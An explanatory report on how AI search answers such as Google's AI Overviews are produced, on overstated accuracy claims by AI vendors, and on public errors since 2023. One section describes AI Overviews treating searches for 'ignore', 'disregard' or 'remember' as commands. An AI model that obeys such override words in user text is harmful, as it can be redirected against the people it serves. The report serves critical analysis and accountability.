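# Overstated AI Capability Claims: Failures in AI Search Answers and the Incentives to Oversell

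## How AI search answers are produced

AI search is web search in which a language model writes a reply, called an AI answer, to the user's question. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. Google shows AI answers, which it calls AI Overviews, at or near the top of many of its results pages, with links to web pages. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity also give AI answers. The companies that sell these products describe them as accurate and reliable, but the products have given wrong answers in public since 2023. Whether those descriptions are overstated depends partly on where the errors come from, and understanding that requires some knowledge of how the software builds an answer.

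Google put answers above its results well before it launched AI Overviews. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from a web page and shows above the ordinary results, so the words are those of the page's author. A copied passage can still mislead. Google has described a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln that returned a snippet with the correct date of Lincoln's death, as if the question made sense. An AI Overview is new text that a model writes from several pages. PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, explains this difference in an August 2026 guide to AI Overviews. Google first tested the feature in May 2023, launched it under its present name in the United States in May 2024, had it running in 200 countries by May 2025 and added France in July 2026. Since 2025 Google has also offered AI Mode, a separate tab where users converse with the model.

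### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. If q is the question and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

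P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

In training, engineers adjust the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that came next in the training text get higher probabilities. Later rounds of training reward answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. The model learns a lot of true information this way because the training text contains a lot of it, but no term in the training formula represents the facts themselves. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" are equally good English, and a model whose training text hardly mentioned the bridge can produce either in the same confident tone. Because a model's false sentences are as polished as its true ones, readers don't get the cues, such as misspellings or pauses, that often reveal a careless web page or an unsure speaker.

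Made-up statements are usually called hallucinations, but people use the word in two ways. Axios' *Google drafts search engine to "ground" AI results in truth* (2024) uses it for models that make things up, while AARP's *Can I Trust Google's AI Search Results?* applies it to any output that sounds plausible but is wrong. A model that accurately repeats a false web page is hallucinating only by AARP's definition. The narrower sense, a statement the model makes up with no basis in its sources or in fact, is more useful. Google relied on this distinction in May 2024, when it attributed the first notorious errors in AI Overviews to misinterpreted queries, misread nuance and a lack of good pages rather than to hallucination, as PPC Land recounts.

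AI search systems use retrieval-augmented generation to try to reduce made-up claims. The system first fetches documents, and the model then writes an answer from them. In the formula, the documents d are added to the question q, so the model computes the probability of each token given both. This makes a date that appears in the documents much more likely than one that does not. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, place Google's feature closer to this method than to a chatbot that answers from its training alone. They also cite earlier research in which retrieval did not eliminate hallucinations or citation errors.

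Retrieval lets readers check an answer's grounding, which is how well the pages it cites support its claims. Google also uses "grounding" to mean supplying the model with pages. A grounded statement can still be false because the cited page may be wrong.

### One question through Google's system

Google has published two accounts of how it produces AI search answers. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes the general design, and *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* describes how sources are selected and checked. When the second appeared in November 2026, Schwartz (2026) quoted it at length in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. In both accounts Google is describing its own product, and outsiders can test the descriptions only by submitting queries and examining the answers.

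Suppose someone types "how long does cooked rice keep, and can I freeze it?" (The mistakes imagined for this question below are illustrations, not observed cases.)

Google's systems first decide whether to show an AI Overview. Google says they show one when it would add something to the ordinary results and they have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google aims to keep Overviews off highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. After the errors of May 2024, 9to5Google reported, Google also tightened its detection of nonsensical queries and limited the use of satire and misleading user-generated content. Google does not publish its thresholds, so Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from a US location between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and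 9.5% for the rest, so the rice question would probably trigger an Overview. The system errs when it shows an Overview for a data void, a search topic with so little reliable material that jokes or errors rise to the top.

The next step is a fairly ordinary search. Google's ranking systems return web pages, the system checks their relevance to the query, and the model receives snippets from them to base its text on. PPC Land notes that any page is eligible if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it with a snippet. The risk at this step is a bad source, such as a forum post by someone who ate two-week-old rice and felt fine. Publishers can also withdraw a whole domain from Google's AI answers, using a control that Google documented in July 2026, and when a good source withdraws, a worse one may take its place.

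The system may also run several extra searches at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the rice question, these might be "cooked rice refrigerator days", "freezing cooked rice" and "reheating frozen rice". Fan-out lets one answer cover both halves of the question, but the answer may then draw on pages that don't appear on the first page of results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Overviews did not appear in the first-page results for the same query, and they infer that Google selects sources by a mechanism distinct from its ranking. Fan-out could explain at least part of that gap without a separate mechanism, since a page that ranks first for "freezing cooked rice" may not appear on the first page for the longer question.

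The extra searches can lose context. For example, a page on storage times in restaurant kitchens with rapid chillers may be right for restaurants but wrong for the person asking. The user's wording also affects the search. Google gives the example that asking AI Mode why an iguana is a good pet may bring a different response from asking why it isn't.

The model writes the answer only after the search system has retrieved material. Google uses a customized version of Gemini, its family of language models, alongside its ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts. For AI Mode, Google has also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Google says that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other products do.

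The model can still make two kinds of error when it writes the answer. It can misread a source, for example by stating that a food keeps for six months in the refrigerator when the page gives four days in the refrigerator and six months in the freezer. It can also invent a statement, such as a three-week limit that appears on no page. In its 2025 account, Google acknowledges both risks for AI Mode, which may misinterpret web content or miss context and may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate".

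In the documentation that Schwartz quotes, the model composes the response from the pages it found "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information", which Google calls corroboration. In choosing which links to display, Google's systems balance relevance and quality against a clear layout on desktop and mobile and a diverse set of helpful sources. These are sensible aims for a results page, but meeting them is not the same as listing the evidence for each sentence. *Google Puts Inline Links Higher In More AI Search Responses* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google moved the links within the text higher up in more of its answers. A more prominent link helps only if the linked page supports the text beside it, and sometimes it does not. For example, a reader who clicks the link for the six-month figure might land on an article about freezing pasta.

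The system runs checks before the answer appears. The 2025 account lists Google's content policies, a spam-detection system called SpamBrain, and filters against harmful, hateful and explicit content. It also describes stricter standards for sources on "Your Money or Your Life" queries, Google's term for subjects where the quality of information is critically important. Overviews for many of those queries include advice to consult an expert or verify the information. The November 2026 documentation also covers checks on the accuracy of responses and links.

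How much these checks can catch depends on the error. A filter for hateful content or spam would not flag a polite sentence that gives the wrong number of days. Comparing the answer with the cited page could expose the garbled freezer figure, but not the forum's two-week figure for rice, because there the answer matches its source.

### Answers people ask for and answers they are given

People who open ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity have chosen to ask an AI. These assistants may answer from the model alone or search the web first, in which case much of the process above applies. AI Overviews, however, appear to people who used a search engine, perhaps only to find a web page. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these readers may not realize that a machine wrote the text. Readers may also trust the text as much as they trust the search engine. In a post about the first erroneous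 Overviews, Google (2024) acknowledged that people trust Search to provide accurate information.

Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that assesses media and technology for children, found no setting that lets children and teenagers use Google Search without AI Overviews and AI Mode. A PC Gamer writer uses a browser extension to hide both features (*AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*).

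Users can open AI Mode by clicking its tab, but since May 2026 a follow-up question to an AI Overview also leads into it. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, described the two as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

PC Gamer reported in May 2026 that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than 1 billion. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. People have to open the Gemini app, so its total is some evidence of demand. The Overviews figure mostly measures exposure, since a person becomes a user by searching.

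For the other assistants, Rijo cites the measurement company Comscore's estimates of how Americans divide their prompts among seven services. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the exact shares.

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* puts Google's traffic at an estimated 14 billion queries a day. If Overviews appeared on 13.7% of them, as in the sample of trending queries, that would be about 1.9 billion a day. The true number could be much higher or lower, because trending queries in the United States are not typical of all searches. Common Sense Media says AI answers appear on most US queries, which is hard to reconcile with the measured rate unless ordinary searches contain many more questions than trending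 ones do. Its 2026 census also found that 75% of American teens and tweens use the AI answers in search results.

### The model behind the answers

Google's AI answers now run on Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Stein (2026), in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, announced its worldwide release in Search on November 12, 2026. Google called it the biggest model upgrade to Search yet. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the promised gains as better handling of typos and multi-part questions, a stronger fan-out and more visual answers. According to *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026), a secondhand explainer, Hydrogen is the default in AI Mode but handles only the hardest questions in AI Overviews. If that is right, a simple question in AI Overviews may still go to another model.

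Hydrogen is also not Google's strongest model. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) describes it as putting speed ahead of deep reasoning. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest frontier model, and at first restricted it to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Consumers need a paid plan to use another model, Gemini 4 Argon, in AI Mode or the Gemini app. Rijo reports that free Gemini accounts have had only the smaller Flash-Lite since October 9. Two people who ask "Gemini" the same question may therefore get answers from quite different models.

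Google also changes how it ranks pages. It released Hydrogen in Search a couple of days after starting a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems. Schwartz objected to the overlap because Google says its AI answers depend closely on those systems. If answers from October differ from answers from late November, it will be hard to tell whether the difference came from the model or from the pages it received.

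## What makes a capability claim overstated

A capability claim is a statement or demonstration by a vendor about what its product can do or how well it does it. The claim is overstated if it would lead a reasonable buyer to expect more than the product could do at the time, or more than the vendor had evidence for. The date matters because AI products change from month to month. The form of the claim matters too, because a percentage, a slogan and a filmed demonstration can mislead in different ways.

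### Five kinds of claim and four faults

A measurable statement gives a quantity or fact that someone could check, such as "right on 90% of health questions". To check that figure, a reader would need to know which questions the company asked, who graded the answers and what the graders counted as right.

Puffery is praise too vague to test, such as "highly effective", and the law generally does not treat it as deception. It can sound like a measurable claim. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company's Gemini models "lead the industry in accuracy". That sounds like a ranking, but it is close to puffery unless the speaker names a benchmark, the rival models and a date.

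An implied claim is one the vendor never states. A demonstration implies that the product will do for an ordinary user what it does on screen. Placement can also imply a claim, since a reader who finds an AI Overview at the top of the page may reasonably infer that Google stands behind the answer.

A promise is about the future, so no one can check it against the outcome when the company makes it. But it implies that the company intends to deliver and has reason to think it can.

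A disclaimer limits the other claims made about a product. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) quotes the fine print below each Overview: "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns more bluntly that Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Both statements are true, but they would be equally true of a product that was wrong once in ten thousand answers and of one that was wrong once in three, so they don't help a reader decide how much checking is worthwhile.

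A disclaimer also works only if readers see it. Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's health warnings are missing when users first see medical advice and appear below the Overview in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny either point. In October 2026, Google gave a fuller warning that explained why generative models may produce hallucinations, but MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that this advice was for people who publish AI-written content.

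Any of these claims can have one or more of four faults:

- **False:** the statement was wrong, in its ordinary meaning, when the company made it.
- **True but misleading:** the words are accurate, but readers are likely to draw a wrong conclusion from them.
- **Unsubstantiated:** the company lacked adequate evidence when it spoke, even if the claim happened to be true.
- **Untestable:** no result could count against the claim, usually because its terms have no fixed meaning.

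Outsiders find it hard to establish that a claim is unsubstantiated. They can see that a company published no evidence, but the company may have private test results.

### Google's accuracy claims for AI Overviews

Liz Reid, then Google's head of Search, made three widely repeated claims in a post that PPC Land dates to May 30, 2024. She was responding to ridicule of AI Overviews that drew on jokes about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza.

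Reid's first claim was that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'", at least not as rival products built on language models might. The claim gives no error rate. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the comparison with rivals leaves room for other kinds of error, so it is hard to imagine a test result that would refute it. Reid supported the claim by saying that Google built Overviews to show only information that top web results back up. But a design goal is weak evidence of how a product behaves, and Reid acknowledged in the same post that some Overviews had misinterpreted web pages and presented inaccurate information.

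Reid's claim may well be true in the narrow sense of "hallucinate", since even the rocks answer had a source, a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Someone who uses the word more broadly would take it as a much stronger claim. The hedge can also be lost when others repeat the claim. Search Engine Land's *Google explains how it is improving its AI Overviews* quoted Reid's "generally" but put the passage under the label "No hallucinations".

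Reid next made a measurable claim, that in Google's tests the accuracy rate of Overviews was "on par with" that of featured snippets, the passages Google copies from web pages. She said that before launch Google had deliberately tried to provoke bad answers, evaluated Overviews on samples of typical queries, and run trials on a share of real search traffic. She did not give either feature's accuracy rate, the number of queries or the grading rules. Without the rates, readers can't tell how often Overviews are wrong. If snippets are right 95% of the time, an equally accurate Overview is wrong once in twenty answers, but if they are right 80% of the time, it is wrong once in five. The two features may also appear on different queries, in which case equal overall rates would not mean equal accuracy on the same question.

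Outsiders can compare Google's AI Overviews and featured snippets directly, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) did for baby care and pregnancy in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*. They found that health and wellness sites were the largest group of sources for both, though snippets also often linked to commercial sites. This finding covers only where the answers come from, and a summary of good sources can still be wrong.

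The most precise of the three claims was that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an Overview. Reid defined violations as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against policy, so an ordinary wrong answer doesn't count. If Overviews appeared on 7 million different queries and 10% of them contained a factual error, Google could find 700,000 wrong answers and no violations. The figure may be accurate, but it misleads anyone who takes it for an error rate. Because it counts unique queries, it also gives a question that a million people ask the same weight as one that a single person asks, and it covers only the violations that Google found.

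Google kept using two of these claims. The hallucination sentence reappears almost unchanged in the March 2025 edition of Google's guide and in the May edition, *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025). Both editions also report "major gains in areas like factuality" without a figure. They no longer give the one-in-7-million rate, saying only that violating content gets through in rare cases.

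Google kept making the comparison with snippets for longer. Zerotech Blog's *Google AI overviews* (2025), apparently a repost of a news article, quotes a Google spokesperson repeating it in August 2025. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports that Google made it again to the Guardian in January 2026, while disputing the newspaper's findings about health answers. Tests from before May 2024 can't support a claim about the product as it was in January 2026, so Google would have needed new tests.

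Google's other statements in 2026 were vaguer. It told the Guardian that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual and helpful. In June, after a German court ruled against it, Google referred to the "overwhelming majority" of responses in a statement to Android Authority. When an outside company published its own accuracy test that spring, The Star reported a Google spokesperson's objection that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The objection is reasonable, but Google is best placed to answer it because it has the real queries and, by Reid's account, has already run evaluations on samples of them.

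### An edited demonstration

On December 6, 2023, Google introduced its Gemini models with a video of about six minutes. In it, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures, and a voice comments on each action almost immediately. The video looked like a spoken conversation with a system watching live video.

Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts, some of which contained help that the video left out. For example, in the video the model appears to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures, but Google had shown it three pictures of a hand together and added the hint that it was a game. Google disclosed these prompts in a separate post for developers. In the description under the video, Google said only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs, although a caption at the start referred to "a series of images".

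Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built on Gemini could look like. If so, the model had produced each output, but the video still gave a false impression of the live experience. The disclaimer didn't correct that impression, because a viewer who knew that Google had cut the pauses would still think the model was following a moving scene. The video became a fair picture of something people could use only in 2025, when Google released live conversation through a phone's camera in the Gemini app.

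### Features advertised before they were ready

In June 2024, Apple promised a version of its assistant Siri that would draw on a user's messages and calendar, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. That September, it began selling the iPhone 16 as a phone built for Apple Intelligence, its name for these and other AI features. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey can't remember the name of a man from a meeting at a café, asks Siri, and gets it immediately.

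No customer could do that. On March 7, 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It also withdrew the advertisement.

The announcement and the advertisement need different tests. Apple could have announced the features honestly and then had trouble building them, so the announcement should be judged by what Apple knew in June 2024. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said a year later that the company had had a working version but could not make it reliable enough. If so, the original promise was at least sincere. The advertisement was a demonstration that ran while the phone was on sale, so viewers would naturally but wrongly conclude that the phone in the shop could answer Ramsey's question.

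In April 2025, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, reviewed Apple's marketing, in particular a web page that listed Apple Intelligence features under the words "Available Now". The reviewers concluded that buyers would take the page to mean that all the features came with the new phone, although Apple released some of them months later and had not released the new Siri at all. Apple had explained the timing in a footnote and in small print, but the reviewers found these neither clear enough nor close enough to the main claim. They recommended that Apple change or drop the claim. Apple disagreed with some of the findings but said it would comply.

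Buyers began suing Apple in March 2025, and shareholders followed in June. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle the buyers' class action without admitting wrongdoing. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the advertisements were false.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Legal research software companies made claims that outsiders could test more rigorously. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI delivered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval-augmented generation cut hallucinations in Westlaw AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero". None of the companies published evidence for these claims.

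*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, tested three of these products and GPT-4, which answered without looking anything up, on 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before running them, so they could not pick the ones that made the products look bad. They tested Lexis+ AI, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 in March and April 2024. They could not test Westlaw's tool until late May, because Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access and granted it only after the first results came out.

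People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support what it said. They counted refusals, and correct answers without citations for their key points, as incomplete. To check the grading, another person scored 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85.4% of them.

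Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate, 18% incomplete and 17% hallucinated. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one question in six, a rate similar to Lexis+ AI's, but 62% of its answers were incomplete, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%, as LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) recounts. Retrieval therefore seems to have reduced hallucinations, but not nearly enough to justify the advertising.

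With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The questions were also meant to probe weaknesses, so the rates don't show how often a lawyer would encounter an error in an average week. But the products were most accurate on questions with false premises and less accurate on the kinds of questions lawyers really ask, so trick questions don't explain the error rates.

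Magesh and colleagues call the vendors' claims overstated, but the claims don't all have the same fault. LexisNexis' "hallucination-free" claim covers linked citations, and it can be true in the sense that the links lead to real cases. But when the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case that a different judge had decided. A real citation is little help to a lawyer if it doesn't answer the question, so "hallucination-free" is misleading here even if it is literally true. The company later explained that it was promising hallucination-free linked citations and "not perfection", which describes the product more clearly.

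The "nearly zero" claim also depends on a definition. The executive seemed to mean only inventing cases, statutes or regulations that do not exist. Many of Westlaw's errors involved real cases. In several, the tool reported the opposite of what the court had decided, and in one it reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Under the study's definition, the claim was false by a wide margin. The overall rate doesn't show whether it was false under the executive's definition, although Westlaw's tool did invent a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules. The researchers did not test CoCounsel, so Casetext's claim remains unsubstantiated, but this study can't show that it was false.

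Magesh and colleagues reported the same range of 17% to 33% when the Journal of Empirical Legal Studies published the work in 2025, but by then the software they had tested was old. LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises readers to treat the study with caution for that reason. The results are good evidence against what the vendors said in 2023 and early 2024, but judging a claim about the products on sale now would take a new test.

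### The Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website cataloging the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed the problems as open, meaning only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them. Weil deleted the post. The claim was measurable and false, and a few hours with the cited papers would have exposed the mistake. It would have been true and still interesting to say that GPT-5 had found obscure proofs Bloom had missed, which is useful work.

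OpenAI's models soon did what Weil had described. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 produced a proof of Erdős problem 728 with help from Aristotle, a program that translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the company's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

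Weil's October 2025 post was wrong about GPT-5 because it described work the model had not done. The post roughly matched what OpenAI's models could do a year later, but the later proofs don't make it accurate. OpenAI also had to correct itself in 2026, when it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that October. This time it had published the arguments along with the claims. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that anyone can run through a checker, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics.

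## Public failures of AI search and assistants since 2023

Checking OpenAI's Erdős claim took a mathematician who knew the literature. Most of the errors that have embarrassed AI search companies were easier to check, and journalists or bloggers often did it. Sometimes the model invented or misread a fact, and sometimes it accurately repeated a page that was a joke or a fabrication, so a fix for one kind of error may do little about the other.

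### Invented and misread facts

Google announced Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini, on February 6, 2023, and promoted it with an animated advertisement on Twitter. In the advertisement, a user asked for new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's answers credited the telescope with "the very first pictures" of any planet beyond the solar system. The Very Large Telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004, Reuters reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023).

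Google's statement about the error gave no cause, but a misreading of a NASA announcement is plausible. Five months earlier, NASA (2022) had announced that astronomers had "for the first time" used Webb to take a direct image of a planet outside the solar system. NASA meant the first time with Webb, and the same post mentions earlier images from other telescopes. Payload's *BardAI Incorrectly Answers JWST Question* also attributes the mistake to phrasing. This explanation is an inference, since outsiders can't tell whether Bard's model processed NASA's post. Journalists can get the same fact wrong. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had credited Webb with the first discovery of such a planet, when Bard's claim was about pictures.

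After Google published the advertisement, its spokesperson said the error highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that the company was starting a program with outside testers that week.

Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% on February 8 and closed more than 7% down, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Investors were reacting both to the telescope error, which Reuters pointed out just before Google presented its AI search plans in Paris, and to the presentation itself, though people often blame the error for the whole loss. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) reports that the shares slid during the presentation, in which analysts at Evercore found "little incremental news". Microsoft had launched an AI version of its search engine, Bing, the day before, and its shares rose about 3% as Alphabet's fell, which fits a worry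 about competition better than one about the error itself. One day's prices can't separate these causes, but the error probably hurt the shares mainly by suggesting that Google was rushing to catch up.

Microsoft's launch contained worse errors, which became public almost a week later. On February 7, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, showed Bing summarizing a quarterly earnings report from the clothing company Gap, then comparing Gap with Lululemon in a table. Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, checked the answers against the companies' reports and published the results in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (dkb.blog, 2023).

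| Item | Bing's figure | Company's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap, sales outlook | growth in the low double digits | decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

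Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?*, checked the same demonstration and found three of the six figures in each company's column wrong. Brereton counted a fourth error for Gap, in its inventory figure. Bing misread some figures, such as Gap's unadjusted gross margin of 37.4%, which it gave as the adjusted one. It hallucinated others, such as the 5.9% operating margin, which appear nowhere in the report, even though it had the right document. Zhao and colleagues point out that such models generate figures instead of copying them. They also counted at least 21 places in Microsoft's 12 published examples where Bing's text had no basis in its sources. One member of the team worked at Alibaba, which has an interest in AI, but anyone can check the financial figures.

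Bing's shopping advice listed a short 16-foot cord as a drawback of a handheld vacuum cleaner, but the article it cited was about a model that has no cord. Brereton guessed that Bing had confused two versions of the product that share a name.

Microsoft had time to notice the mistakes in its Bing Chat demo because it had recorded the searches the day before, according to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*. The company told Gordon that it was "expecting that the system may make mistakes during this preview period" and wanted feedback to improve the models. It did not mention a specific fix.

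Apple Intelligence condenses a stack of notifications from one app into a short summary without the user asking a question, and some of these summaries have been false. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* reported that in December 2024 the feature turned several BBC News alerts into a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. Another summary stated that Luke Littler had won a darts final he had not yet played.

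In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes a third example that hints at the cause. The feature shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison understood that Apple was using a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a phone. Small models generally make more mistakes than large ones, but the task is also harder than it looks, because headlines have few spare words and dropping "warrant" from this one changes the story.

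The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). In January 2025, Apple switched it off for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its phone software. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reports that Apple also labeled the feature as a beta, italicized the remaining summaries, warned that they might contain mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen. The italics helped because the false headline had appeared under the BBC's name, giving readers little reason to suspect that Apple's software had written it.

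### Searches read as commands

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews responded to searches for "disregard", "ignore" or "remember" as if the words were orders, though the people searching perhaps wanted a definition. Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) quotes Google's reply that Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and that a fix would come soon. Google's head of search later confirmed that the system had treated "ignore" as a command, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). Language models can easily make this mistake because they typically receive the operator's instructions and the user's words as one sequence of tokens and have to learn in training which parts to obey.

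Similar misreadings appeared in June. *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) describes a user who apparently searched for the phrase "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that seemed flirtatious. These errors did little harm, but AI Overviews had taken over single-word searches from Google's dictionary box, which had long handled them without trouble.

### Jokes taken as fact

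AI Overviews became notorious within two weeks of their US launch in May 2024. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* confirmed that, when asked how many rocks a person should eat, the feature suggested one to three a day, and traced the idea to The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Google said that practically no one had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread and that few web pages treat it seriously, which it called a data void.

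Data voids are a problem for any search engine, because a ranking system puts the best available page first even when that page is bad. On an ordinary results page, though, a reader who sees a link to The Onion can usually tell that the article is a joke. An AI Overview restates the joke as advice and removes most of the clues that it is one. In this case even the link looked respectable, because it led to the geological software company's copy of the article.

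The data void explains Google's advice to eat rocks better than its advice to put glue on pizza. Many people have written seriously about how to keep cheese on a pizza, and Platformer points out that Google's older search had handled the question well. Google attributed the glue answer to sarcastic posts on discussion forums, which suggests that the system used a joke when better sources were available. Platformer also lists wrong answers about the race and religion of US presidents, another well-covered subject. These examples weaken a Google spokesperson's defense that the errors came from "generally very uncommon queries".

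Google also said many of the screenshots were fakes. It said that supposed answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Platformer, which was scathing about the launch, agreed that many of the most popular screenshots were fake. Google encouraged anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. Getting the same answer would confirm a screenshot, but a different answer proves little once Google has changed the system. The rocks answer no longer appeared by the time Platformer published its article.

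Google said it had made more than a dozen technical improvements and that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one". It limited satire and forum posts, restricted Overviews on queries where they weren't proving helpful, and refined the rules for showing them on health topics. In June, Fortune (2024) described a feedback loop in which coverage of the glue answer became material for new answers about glue. Fortune's reporters got no Overviews when they tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue.

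Data voids affect searches about small businesses as well as absurd questions, because the web contains very little about most small businesses. PPC Land reports that Anna Mae's, a bakery, had to deny an AI Overview's false statement that it would close on July 31. Google told CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, that such problems can occur when the web lacks good information on a topic. That explanation may be right, but it doesn't help a bakery whose customers may believe it has closed. PPC Land notes that CBC's account identifies no formal way to report a factual error in an Overview.

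Google still shows Overviews where sources are missing. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October that they often appear when Google can't match any specific web page to the query. In one, Google suggested that the user's text might be "a typo or random keyboard input". This is a sensible reply to gibberish, but it is hard to reconcile with Google's 2024 statement that Overviews show only information that top web results back up.

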